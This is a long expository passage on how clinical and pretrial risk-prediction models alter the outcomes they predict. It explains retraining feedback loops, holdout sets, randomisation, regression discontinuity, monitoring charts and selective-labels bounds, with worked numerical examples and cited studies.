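A model can look worse because doctors acted on its warnings. Suppose the hospital starts recording severity and adopts a model with the correct untreated risks, 10% for mild patients and 40% for severe ones. Another thousand patients arrive, again half mild and half severe. The rule is to treat anyone above 25%, so the doctors treat all the severe patients and none of the mild ones. The drug halves the risk, so 100 severe patients have the event instead of 200. Fifty mild patients also have the event.

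The rule has reduced the number of events from 165, when doctors used their own judgement, to 150, with 500 patients treated in both cases. Yet the model's scores are poor. It predicted 250 events, so its observed/expected ratio is 0.60. Its AUC is also 0.60, whereas the same predictions would have scored 0.64 if doctors had kept using their own judgement and 0.70 if nobody had been given the drug. A hospital that looked only at these figures might withdraw a model that was preventing events.

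Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, warn that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They add that refitting the model may not be the best response.

### The retraining cycle

Refitting to recent records is nevertheless a common remedy for a model whose accuracy has fallen. Here is what happens if the hospital does it after every thousand patients and the doctors always follow the 25% rule:

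| Round | Predicted risk, severe patients | Severe patients treated | Events among severe patients | Events in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 500 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 200 | 250 |
| 3 | 40% | 500 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 200 | 250 |

After the first round, 20% of severe patients in the records have the event. The retrained model therefore predicts 20%, the doctors stop treating, and the risk returns to 40%. Each version perfectly fits the records it was trained on, but under every second version, 100 patients have an event that the drug would have prevented.

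Pooling all the records since the model's adoption doesn't solve the problem. The prediction for severe patients then settles near the treatment threshold of 25%, and doctors withhold the drug in about one round in four. With a threshold of 30%, the prediction would settle near 30%, even though the disease and the drug are the same.

The predictions can also settle if doctors increase treatment gradually as the predicted risk rises. Suppose the share of severe patients they treat is always twice the predicted risk, so that a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 80%. Successive versions of the model then predict 40%, 24%, 30%, 28% and 29%, and eventually settle at 28.6%. That prediction matches the outcome rate when doctors act on it, so it would pass a calibration test on new records. But it is far below the untreated risk of 40%, and the doctors now treat only 57% of severe patients. Liley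 and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study repeated updates of this kind, including the model's stability and the effect on patients' outcomes.

### No untreated patients left to learn from

Recording who got the drug doesn't break the cycle in rounds where every severe patient gets it and no mild patient does. Positivity fails because no severe patient goes untreated, so weighting can't recover the severe patients' untreated risk. Regression can't either, because the severe patients and the treated patients are the same 500 people. Their observed 20% risk is consistent with an untreated risk of 40% that the drug halved, or an untreated risk of 20% that the drug didn't change.

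Doctors rarely follow a rule so strictly. If they overruled it for 5% of severe patients, 25 would go untreated, and each would be weighted to represent 20 severe patients. Around 10 of the 25 would have the event, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 60% for the untreated risk. Unless the records contain the doctors' reasons for making these exceptions, the outcomes of these 25 patients are also a poor basis for estimating the untreated risk of the other 475.

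### How a harmful model can keep a good score

Good scores after deployment can be just as misleading as bad ones. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. They consider a rule that treats everyone whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be bad, such as a heart attack, or good, such as surviving a year. Write π_0 for the old treatment policy and π_f for the new one based on the model. A model and threshold are self-fulfilling if

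AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π_0)

and the model is harmful for a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under π_f than under π_0.

Their example builds on the earlier one about radiotherapy and fast-growing tumours. A medical centre used to give palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it now uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with a good chance of surviving that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose the treatment, although they are the ones it helps.

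With some invented numbers, we can see what happens to the AUC:

| | Survivors if everyone has radiotherapy | Survivors under the model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (500 patients) | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing tumours (500 patients) | 200 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new rule causes 100 deaths within six months, but the AUC rises because the model ranks patients better when the two groups' survival rates are further apart. Taking an effective treatment away from the group with the worse prognosis widens that gap. *From algorithms to action* points out that even a prospective validation with the model in use would find it accurate, since patients with fast-growing tumours did badly, as the model predicted.

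Doctors use predictions this way. van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that seems futile. Whether this harms anyone depends on how well the treatment would have worked for those patients, which a survival score can't measure.

The direction of the change in AUC can still be informative if we know what doctors did before. Suppose they used to treat everyone or no one, and the model now divides patients into two groups, treating one and not the other. Care has changed for only one group. If the gap between the groups has widened, either the better-off group has improved or the worse-off group has deteriorated, and the old policy determines which. This gives eight cases:

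| Predicted outcome | Old policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat patients with a high chance of it) | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good (treat patients with a high chance of it) | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad (treat patients at high risk) | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad (treat patients at high risk) | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

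The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row, where a higher AUC means harm. If nobody had been getting the drug before the 25% rule, the example of the thousand patients would belong in the last row. The AUC would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60 because the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating".

The proof assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the old policy was the same for everyone, and that the mix of patients doesn't change. Few hospitals meet these conditions. The doctors in the thousand-patient example had been treating 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, so the rule changed care for both groups and no row of the table applies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model introduced without a proper evaluation did harm, and they don't recommend it for evaluating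 new models.

They also calculated the change in AUC for many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. These experiments used no patient data, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. It would be easy to miss, because according to the paper, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance.

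### Calibrated before and after

In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has changed nobody's risk of the outcome.

The argument is short. Take a group of patients who share a predicted risk of 30%. If the model was calibrated on the old records, 30% of such patients used to have the event. If it is calibrated on the new ones, 30% still do. So the group's risk hasn't changed. But the change in a group's risk is

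(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on the risk)

and a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Either the doctors treat this group as they did before, or they treat it differently and the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far, because the model could help doctors stop a treatment that doesn't help. If the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, they would have lived just as long and avoided the side effects.

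The argument also requires that everyone with the same prediction be alike. Real models give the same risk to many different kinds of patient, and after deployment some of these patients may do better while others do worse. If the changes cancel out, the model stays calibrated even though it has affected many people, so stable calibration doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

### Retraining in simulated intensive care

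*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed figures on retraining. It uses the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, but simulates doctors' responses to the predictions. A 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, explains the method.

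For the retraining test, the researchers split the records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. In the next period, they changed the outcome to survival for a share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as though a warning had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They set each version's alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

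Even when warnings saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm, fell from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% when the model had no influence, 48% when warnings saved 5% of these patients and 41% when they saved half. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the retrained model did for the severe patients.

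The simulation's design may partly explain why saving so few people did such surprisingly large damage. The researchers also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. These deaths are nearly impossible to predict from the records, so a model needs a lower threshold to still catch 90% of all deaths, which means more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

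They tried adding a variable showing whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, and separately tried removing such patients from the data. Neither change fully restored specificity.

A model can also spoil the data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated using a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, then trained a mortality model on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The researchers building the second model might not know that the first had affected their data.

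In a third simulation, both models ran at once. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other prediction may then be out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, the accuracy of the kidney model fell from 45% to 33%. The 33% figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted every outdated prediction as a failure, including any that would have been right.

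### Scores that reflect treatment already under way

Treatment can also begin before the prediction. Hospital warning systems often recalculate a patient's risk throughout their stay, so doctors may already be treating the problem when the model produces a score. This is a particular problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and starts antibiotics. If the model uses these orders as inputs, its score may rise because the doctor has already recognised the illness.

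Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and the system raises an alarm for 70 of them before they meet the formal definition. If doctors were already treating 50 of those 70 when the alarm went off, only 20 alarms came early enough to prompt treatment. The system's sensitivity is 70% if every alarm before the formal diagnosis counts, but 20% if only alarms before treatment count. Kamran and colleagues (2024) took the second approach to evaluating sepsis predictions.

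Successful treatment can instead lower a model's score. If an alarm leads to antibiotics that stop the infection, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm will count as false. A low AUC could therefore mean that a model is poor or that doctors are using it well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this kind of benefit may change how to interpret a 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues of a widely used commercial sepsis model.

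### What is known from real health services?

Long-running models don't always lose accuracy. Scotland's health service used the third version of SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission, from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) tested its successor by training a model once, on data up to May 2014, and using it to make predictions until 2017. The model's AUC did not fall.

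This is reassuring about ordinary changes in the population, but we can learn little from it about the effect of the scores themselves. The older version was in use throughout, so the training and test data both reflect how doctors responded to it. If they responded similarly each year, the new model would look stable whether the old scores had prevented many admissions or none.

Retraining can work well when the changes in the data come from outside the model's influence. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) took a model trained on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from the following six years. Its performance dropped mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same result.

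Neither study measures how much a model's own predictions altered the outcomes, and the estimates of damage from retraining come from simulated responses, so the size of the problem in working hospitals is uncertain. It should be small where doctors ignore a score or have no effective treatment to offer, and largest where a score helps doctors prevent many events. A hospital can't tell from a falling AUC whether new kinds of patient are arriving or the model's warnings are preventing events. It should probably retrain the model in the first case, but in the second, retraining could make the warnings less effective.

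## What data make it possible to check a model already in use?

A hospital that wants to know why its model's AUC has fallen needs to find out what would have happened without the score, or without the treatment. It can hide some scores, randomise some treatments, compare patients on either side of the treatment threshold, or record decisions in more detail. These methods estimate different risks, and some are more likely to harm patients than others.

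### Holding patients out

A holdout set is a randomly chosen group of patients whose risk scores the hospital never computes or shows. Doctors treat these patients using their own judgement, and the hospital retrains the model only on data from this group. Liley and colleagues suggested the idea in their 2021 paper on model updating, and *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops it in detail.

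Suppose the hospital with the 25% rule withholds the score for 200 of its next thousand patients, half of them mild and half severe. For these patients, the doctors go back to treating 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones.

| | Held out | Treated | Events | Model-unseen risk | Events among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 9 | 9% | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 24 | 24% | 8 of 20 (40%) |

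A model fitted to all 200 patients predicts 9% and 24%, which are the correct model-unseen risks. It avoids the retraining cycle, but it is still the wrong model for the 25% rule, which is based on untreated risk. Doctors who applied the rule to these predictions would treat nobody, and 250 patients in every thousand would have the event. To estimate the untreated risk, the hospital must also weight the untreated patients in the holdout set, which gives 10% and 40%.

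The holdout set makes that step possible because doctors who don't see the score leave some severe patients untreated, so positivity holds again. Exchangeability is still an assumption, since the 20 untreated severe patients may have been healthier than the treated ones. With only 20 patients, the 40% estimate also has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Doctors must also treat the held-out patients as if the model had never existed. They may not do so if they have learned from other patients' charts what produces a high score, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving some doctors only held-out patients.

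The 200 patients have 33 events, compared with 30 if the hospital had scored them, so this holdout set costs three events. A larger one would cost more but produce a better model for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient scored by a model trained on n people. If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N. A health service with four times as many patients would therefore need a holdout set only twice as large.

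They applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods of calculation gave best holdout sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, each about 3% of the total. The expected numbers of cases were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. The researchers didn't have the original records, so they based these figures on published results and synthetic data. They advise choosing a size slightly too large, since harm can rise faster when the set is too small.

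### Is it fair to the patients held out?

The objection to a hold-out set is that its patients get worse care for other people's benefit, probably without being asked. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a doctor with access to a useful score ought to consider it. Researchers usually justify randomising patients by equipoise, meaning that experts don't know which option is better. That is hard to claim here, because withholding a score known to help does harm, and a score that doesn't help shouldn't be in use at all.

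The main reply is that without a holdout set, every future patient gets a worse score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that if a score has some lasting error, the resulting harm grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout set and frequent enough updates, the harm grows more slowly. The proof assumes that true risks keep drifting and that errors in the score translate directly into harm. They also argue, but do not prove, that no other method can avoid lasting error. That argument is weaker where a hospital records treatments and the reasons for them.

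Another reply is that held-out patients can still have any treatment and lose only the score. How much this loss matters depends on the illness. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because the danger is rarely immediate and GPs consider many things besides the score. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its prediction every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could be fatal and the hospital patients may be too ill to consent.

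Filling the holdout set with volunteers would deal with consent, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model might work badly for people who rarely volunteer. Holding out whole clinics gives everyone at a clinic the same care, but care then depends on where people live. A holdout set is easiest to justify when a model is first introduced, because nobody knows yet whether it helps, so equipoise is a reasonable claim.

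### Showing scores at random

The same random split can measure how displaying the scores changes patients' risk. The outcome rate among patients whose scores are hidden gives the model-unseen risk, the rate among those whose scores are displayed gives the current-practice risk, and the difference is the deployment effect. In the thousand-patient example, displaying the scores lowers the risk from 16.5% to 15%. A hospital would need about 9,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, and it would still need weighting to estimate the untreated risk.

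Randomising patient by patient assumes that showing one patient's score doesn't affect decisions about other patients. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that it often does. People like to decide consistently, so someone who sees a score for only some cases may ignore it in all of them. Suppose a doctor starts following scores only after seeing them for more than 60% of patients. A trial that shows scores for half the patients would find no effect, even though showing them for all patients would have an effect.

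The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a busy doctor may respond to every high score when half of the scores are displayed but ignore many when all are. These behaviours are hypothetical but plausible enough to affect the choice of design. Randomising by doctor or clinic avoids much of the problem but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another.

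Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that used a stepped-wedge design to test a score for emergency admissions in primary care. In this design, every clinic eventually gets the score, starting at a randomly assigned time. This is easier to defend than permanently withholding the score from some clinics, but researchers must separate the score's effect from other changes over time.

### Randomising the treatment

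Hiding scores doesn't tell researchers why some patients went untreated. Randomising the drug avoids that problem and lets them measure the untreated risk directly. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that researchers then know the exact weights and don't have to estimate them.

Withholding a drug at random to check a model can do considerable harm. Suppose the hospital withholds the drug from 50 randomly chosen severe patients. Their untreated risk is 40% and their treated risk is 20%, so we would expect 20 events instead of 10. The resulting estimate of untreated risk would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%. Halving the interval's width would take 200 patients and lead to 40 extra events. An ethics committee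 would be very unlikely to approve this for a drug already known to work.

Randomising only near the decision threshold is easier to defend. If the hospital set the threshold at 25% because the drug's benefits there barely outweigh its side effects and cost, a patient at 26% loses little by going without it. But the results apply only to patients near 25%, so they can't show whether the model's predictions of 40% are accurate.

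### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A strict threshold creates something close to this experiment by itself. Patients with predicted risks of 24.9% and 25.1% should have similar prospects, but only those above the threshold get the drug. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers fit a curve to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the curves at the threshold. For patients at the threshold, the curve fitted to untreated patients estimates the risk without the drug, and the curve fitted to treated patients estimates the risk with it.

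This design requires no change to how patients are treated under the existing rule. It assumes that risk would change smoothly across the threshold if nobody were treated, and that staff don't adjust a patient's data to move them across it. If doctors sometimes ignore the rule, the jump measures the effect of recommending the drug, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking it. The design also needs more patients than a trial, because only those near the threshold contribute much information.

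Hospitals often change their models and thresholds, and the standard method does not work when they do, because earlier patients' outcomes influence the update and the update determines who gets treated next. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) calculate what each patient's score would have been under every version of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose scores are similar across all versions. Updates can even help, because they can place similar patients in both the treated and untreated groups. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets treated while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

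The researchers tested the method on simulated cardiovascular programmes with 3,000 patients each. The estimates were close when only the threshold changed. For example, referring people to a prevention programme raised attendance by an estimated 24.0 percentage points, compared with a true figure of 24.7. Changing the model itself made the estimates less accurate. After recalibration, the estimated effect on cardiovascular events was 13.2 points (confidence interval 3.9 to 22.5), while the true effect was 9.0. The researchers advise against updating early or often, because a model can end up fitting random noise.

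### Keeping better records

To check a model without changing care, a hospital would need to record each score, when the doctor saw it, any treatment already under way, what the doctor did, and why. If the recorded reasons are complete, weighting the untreated patients to represent all patients gives an estimate of the risk without treatment.

To estimate the model-unseen risk from these logs, we must also assume what doctors would do without the score. If they would still treat 80% of severe patients, the risk for that group is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%, as in the holdout set. But nobody can check the 80% figure while every doctor sees every score.

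This approach doesn't deprive anyone of care, but Chislett and colleagues say that most British health services lack the systems to record so much. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a complicated decision. This is a serious problem for estimating model-unseen risk, but less of one for untreated risk. Estimating untreated risk requires knowing who was treated and what guided the choice, including the score, but not how much the score contributed. Logs can't help if doctors always follow the rule, so a hospital may also need to randomise a few treatments.

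### Do the predictions change outcomes at all?

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that researchers can run before they build a model. The researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. The coin toss is essential because real predictions would separate sicker people from healthier ones, and the groups' outcomes would then differ even if nobody had read the predictions.

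If the event rates in the two groups are a and b, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. Suppose doctors give severe patients the drug only if the prediction is "high risk". The rates are then 40% and 20%, and N is about 40. However, this is the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 80 patients per group. The number rises steeply as the effect shrinks, and Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

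The test was tried on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement stood in for the prediction and a click for the outcome. In the full data, placement significantly affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

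A significant result shows that predictions affect outcomes, but a null result doesn't show that they are harmless, because they could help some people and hurt as many others. In a hospital, the test would also be harder to justify than hiding scores, because a random "low risk" label could mislead a doctor, who would at least know if a score were missing.

### Confidence intervals for a model that shapes its own data

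Ordinary confidence intervals assume that chance errors in one dataset are unrelated to those in the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that retraining a deployed model breaks this assumption, because the previous version influenced the new data. They split the error in each new version into the sampling error in the latest data and the error inherited from the previous version.

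In the earlier example, doctors treat a share of severe patients equal to twice the predicted risk. If one version of the model predicts p, the event rate in the next round is 0.4 × (1 − p). A prediction that is 3 points too high by chance therefore lowers the next event rate by 1.2 points. After many rounds, these inherited errors make the variance of the predictions 1.19 times what sampling error alone would produce, and about 93% of nominal 95% intervals contain the value where the predictions settle. If the drug prevented every event, the feedback would be twice as strong, and only 76% of the intervals would contain that value.

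Gao and colleagues correct the intervals by using slightly altered versions of the model to estimate how strongly the data respond to it. They tested the method on synthetic data, a partly simulated education programme, and a system that learns which language model should answer a query. Ordinary intervals could miss the settling point far too often, even after repeated retraining. The corrected intervals are still for the settling point rather than the untreated risk.

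### Watching for deterioration

A hospital also needs to notice quickly when a model goes wrong. One common tool is the CUSUM chart, which adds up the gaps between outcomes and predictions as patients arrive. Gaps due to chance tend to cancel out, but a persistent error accumulates until the total crosses a limit and sets off an alarm.

Weighting the untreated patients can allow for treatment, but the weights go out of date as doctors' trust in the model changes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite a sepsis warning system in which users' earlier experience of the system affected how likely they were to engage with an alert. They propose monitoring only patients who received standard care, and comparing outcomes among people with the same predicted risk. This works if treatment is unrelated to untreated risk among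 people with the same predicted risk.

The chart can also detect a change in untreated risk when doctors select sicker patients for treatment, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a 20% prediction, those left untreated always have a risk 4 percentage points below what the whole group's would be without treatment. If their event rate rises from 16% to 21%, the whole group's untreated risk has also risen by 5 points. Detecting this rise doesn't require knowing the group's true untreated risk.

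If doctors trust a model too much, its deterioration can take longer to detect. In one of the simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect it because few of those patients remained untreated.

Randomising treatment doesn't always make it faster to detect when a model's predictions go wrong. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. Randomisation sped up detection when the predictions for patients with an appointment went wrong, because doctors otherwise rarely arranged one, but slowed it when the errors were in predictions for patients without an appointment, because it left fewer of them to observe. A monitoring chart that ignored treatment was erratic. It was sometimes the fastest,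 but partly because the model had appeared to get worse as soon as doctors began using it.

The 2022 paper also tested its method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using past records from 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By then the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery, and some patients may have had covid-19. The chart couldn't distinguish between these possible causes, so hospital staff would have had to investigate before deciding whether to retrain the model.

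## How is risk on release estimated when detained defendants have no outcome?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court, set cash bail or order detention while the case is pending. The defendant has not been convicted, so judges should normally avoid detention unless the defendant seems too likely to miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Many courts give judges a risk score to help them estimate how likely this is.

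Detention is the treatment here, so the untreated risk that the score should estimate is the chance of misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) if the judge releases the defendant. Unlike a patient on a statin, who can still have a heart attack, a defendant in jail can't skip court, so the records contain no useful outcome for anyone the judge detained. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. A model fitted to the remaining records estimates the risk among people a judge thought safe enough to release.

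Weighting the released defendants would solve the problem if exchangeability and positivity held, but both are doubtful in court. Judges hear information that is missing from the data, and they detain some kinds of defendant almost every time. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They suggest trusting the judges in such cases and recording an offence for every defendant whom practically all judges would detain. That is reasonable if judges agree because they are right. But they would also agree if a rule denied release to everyone accused of murder, regardless of what those defendants would have done if released.

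### From 14% to 44%

Suppose judges release 70% of defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. That is 14 out of every 100 defendants. If the judges had also released the other 30, anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct, so the misconduct rate with everyone released is between 14% and 44%.

These worst-case bounds assume nothing about how judges choose. Their width equals the share of defendants detained, however many cases there are. Researchers can narrow them only with another source of information or an assumption about the 30 missing outcomes.

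### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release far more people than others. If a court assigns cases to whoever is on duty, a strict judge and a lenient one will see similar defendants. Suppose the figures above come from two such judges with 1,000 cases each:

| | Released | Misconduct | Rate among those released | Possible rate if everyone were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 500 | 80 | 16% | 8% to 58% |
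| Lenient judge | 900 | 200 | 22% | 20% to 30% |
| Both | 1,400 | 280 | 20% | 14% to 44% |

The lenient judge detained only 100 people, so only 100 outcomes are missing. Because the two groups of defendants are alike, the range of 20% to 30% applies to both.

The same comparison can test an algorithm. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and let the algorithm pick the 400 with the highest predicted risk to detain as well. That leaves 500 released, the same number as under the strict judge, and we know what all 500 did. If 60 of them committed misconduct, compared with the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. (Strictly, this tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, since the 100 people the judge detained stay in jail.)

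Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made comparisons of this kind with about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on released defendants and simulated its use in place of the judges. They estimated that the model could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while detaining as many people as before, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The paper calls failure to appear "crime" in these figures. New York law told judges to consider only that risk.

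The headline figures, which estimate the gains from replacing judges with a model, need stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges does. When the simulation only detains more of the people a lenient judge released, every outcome it needs is known. But replacing judges with a model would also mean releasing some people they detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues filled in those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. If judges saw danger in the people they detained that their records don't show, the simulated gains are too large. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

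The judges' goals are also somewhat uncertain. A judge who cares most about violence may look like a poor predictor of missed hearings. Still, in later work, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

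### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Researchers can estimate the untreated risk by extending the trend among real judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, and for whom every defendant's outcome would be observed. In the two-judge example, misconduct rises from 16% at a release rate of 50% to 22% at a release rate of 90%. A straight line through those points reaches about 24% at a release rate of 100%. This estimate assumes that 38 of the 100 people detained by the lenient judge would have committed misconduct. A curve that bends upwards would give a higher figure, and the data are consistent with any figure between 20% and 30%.

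*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applies this method to New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, of whom 30% committed misconduct, so the worst-case bounds on the misconduct rate if everyone were released are about 22% and 50%. Some judges released 85% or more, so the extrapolation to a 100% release rate is fairly short.

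Arnold and colleagues wanted to estimate a whole risk model, and a linear model needs only a few averages. One is the overall misconduct rate. The others are averages of misconduct multiplied by each input, such as the share of defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would also commit misconduct if released. The researchers extrapolated each average to a release rate of 100% and calculated the model's coefficients from the results.

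The correction lowered the model's Brier score by about 12.5%, from 0.24. The original score was poor, since giving every defendant a 50% risk would score 0.25. A further adjustment, which removed racial disparities among defendants with the same potential outcome, barely reduced accuracy. However, the researchers calculated the Brier scores from the same extrapolated averages they had used to fit the model, so an error in the extrapolation would also make the measured improvement wrong.

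The method requires judges to receive similar cases within each court and period, and defendants' recorded characteristics support this. It also requires that judges influence misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This assumption is common in such research, but it fails if, for example, lenient judges also send more people to drug treatment. "Released" would then mean something different under each judge, which is the consistency problem again. Finally, the trend must keep its shape up to a release rate of 100%, where there are no judges to check it against.

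### Limiting how much the records can hide

Where there are too few judges to compare, researchers can instead state how different the detained defendants might be. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a general way to do it. Let A be 1 for a detained defendant and 0 for a released one, and let Y^0 be 1 if the person would commit misconduct when released. The gap between detained and released people with the same records is

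δ(x) = P(Y^0 = 1 | A = 1, X = x) − P(Y^0 = 1 | A = 0, X = x)

and the risk for everyone with those records is

P(Y^0 = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X = x) + P(A = 1 | X = x) × δ(x)

The records supply everything on the right except δ(x). The researcher restricts it to a range:

δ_low(x) ≤ δ(x) ≤ δ_high(x)

Setting both limits to zero gives exchangeability. Setting them as far apart as possible gives the worst-case bounds. In between, a natural choice is to limit how many times riskier or safer the detained defendants can be. If all the defendants in our example have identical records, the results are:

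| Risk of detained defendants, compared with released ones | Their risk if released | Risk of all defendants if released |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| Two-thirds to one and a half times as high | 13% to 30% | 18% to 23% |
| The same to twice as high | 20% to 40% | 20% to 26% |
| Anything | 0% to 100% | 14% to 44% |

Many older methods of sensitivity analysis assume a limit on how strongly a hidden fact could have influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think that limit is hard to judge when someone else made the decision, and it seems easier to discuss how much riskier the detained people might be than those released.

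The limits can come from differences between judges, as described above, or from a related outcome observed for everyone. A lender, for instance, can check whether the applicants it rejected defaulted on other credit.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which learns about default only when it offers a loan and the applicant accepts. The group of applicants classed as high-risk changed considerably with the amount of hidden confounding they allowed. When they allowed none, the bank's benchmark score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how much confounding would be needed to eliminate that difference.

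### What happens when judges see a score?

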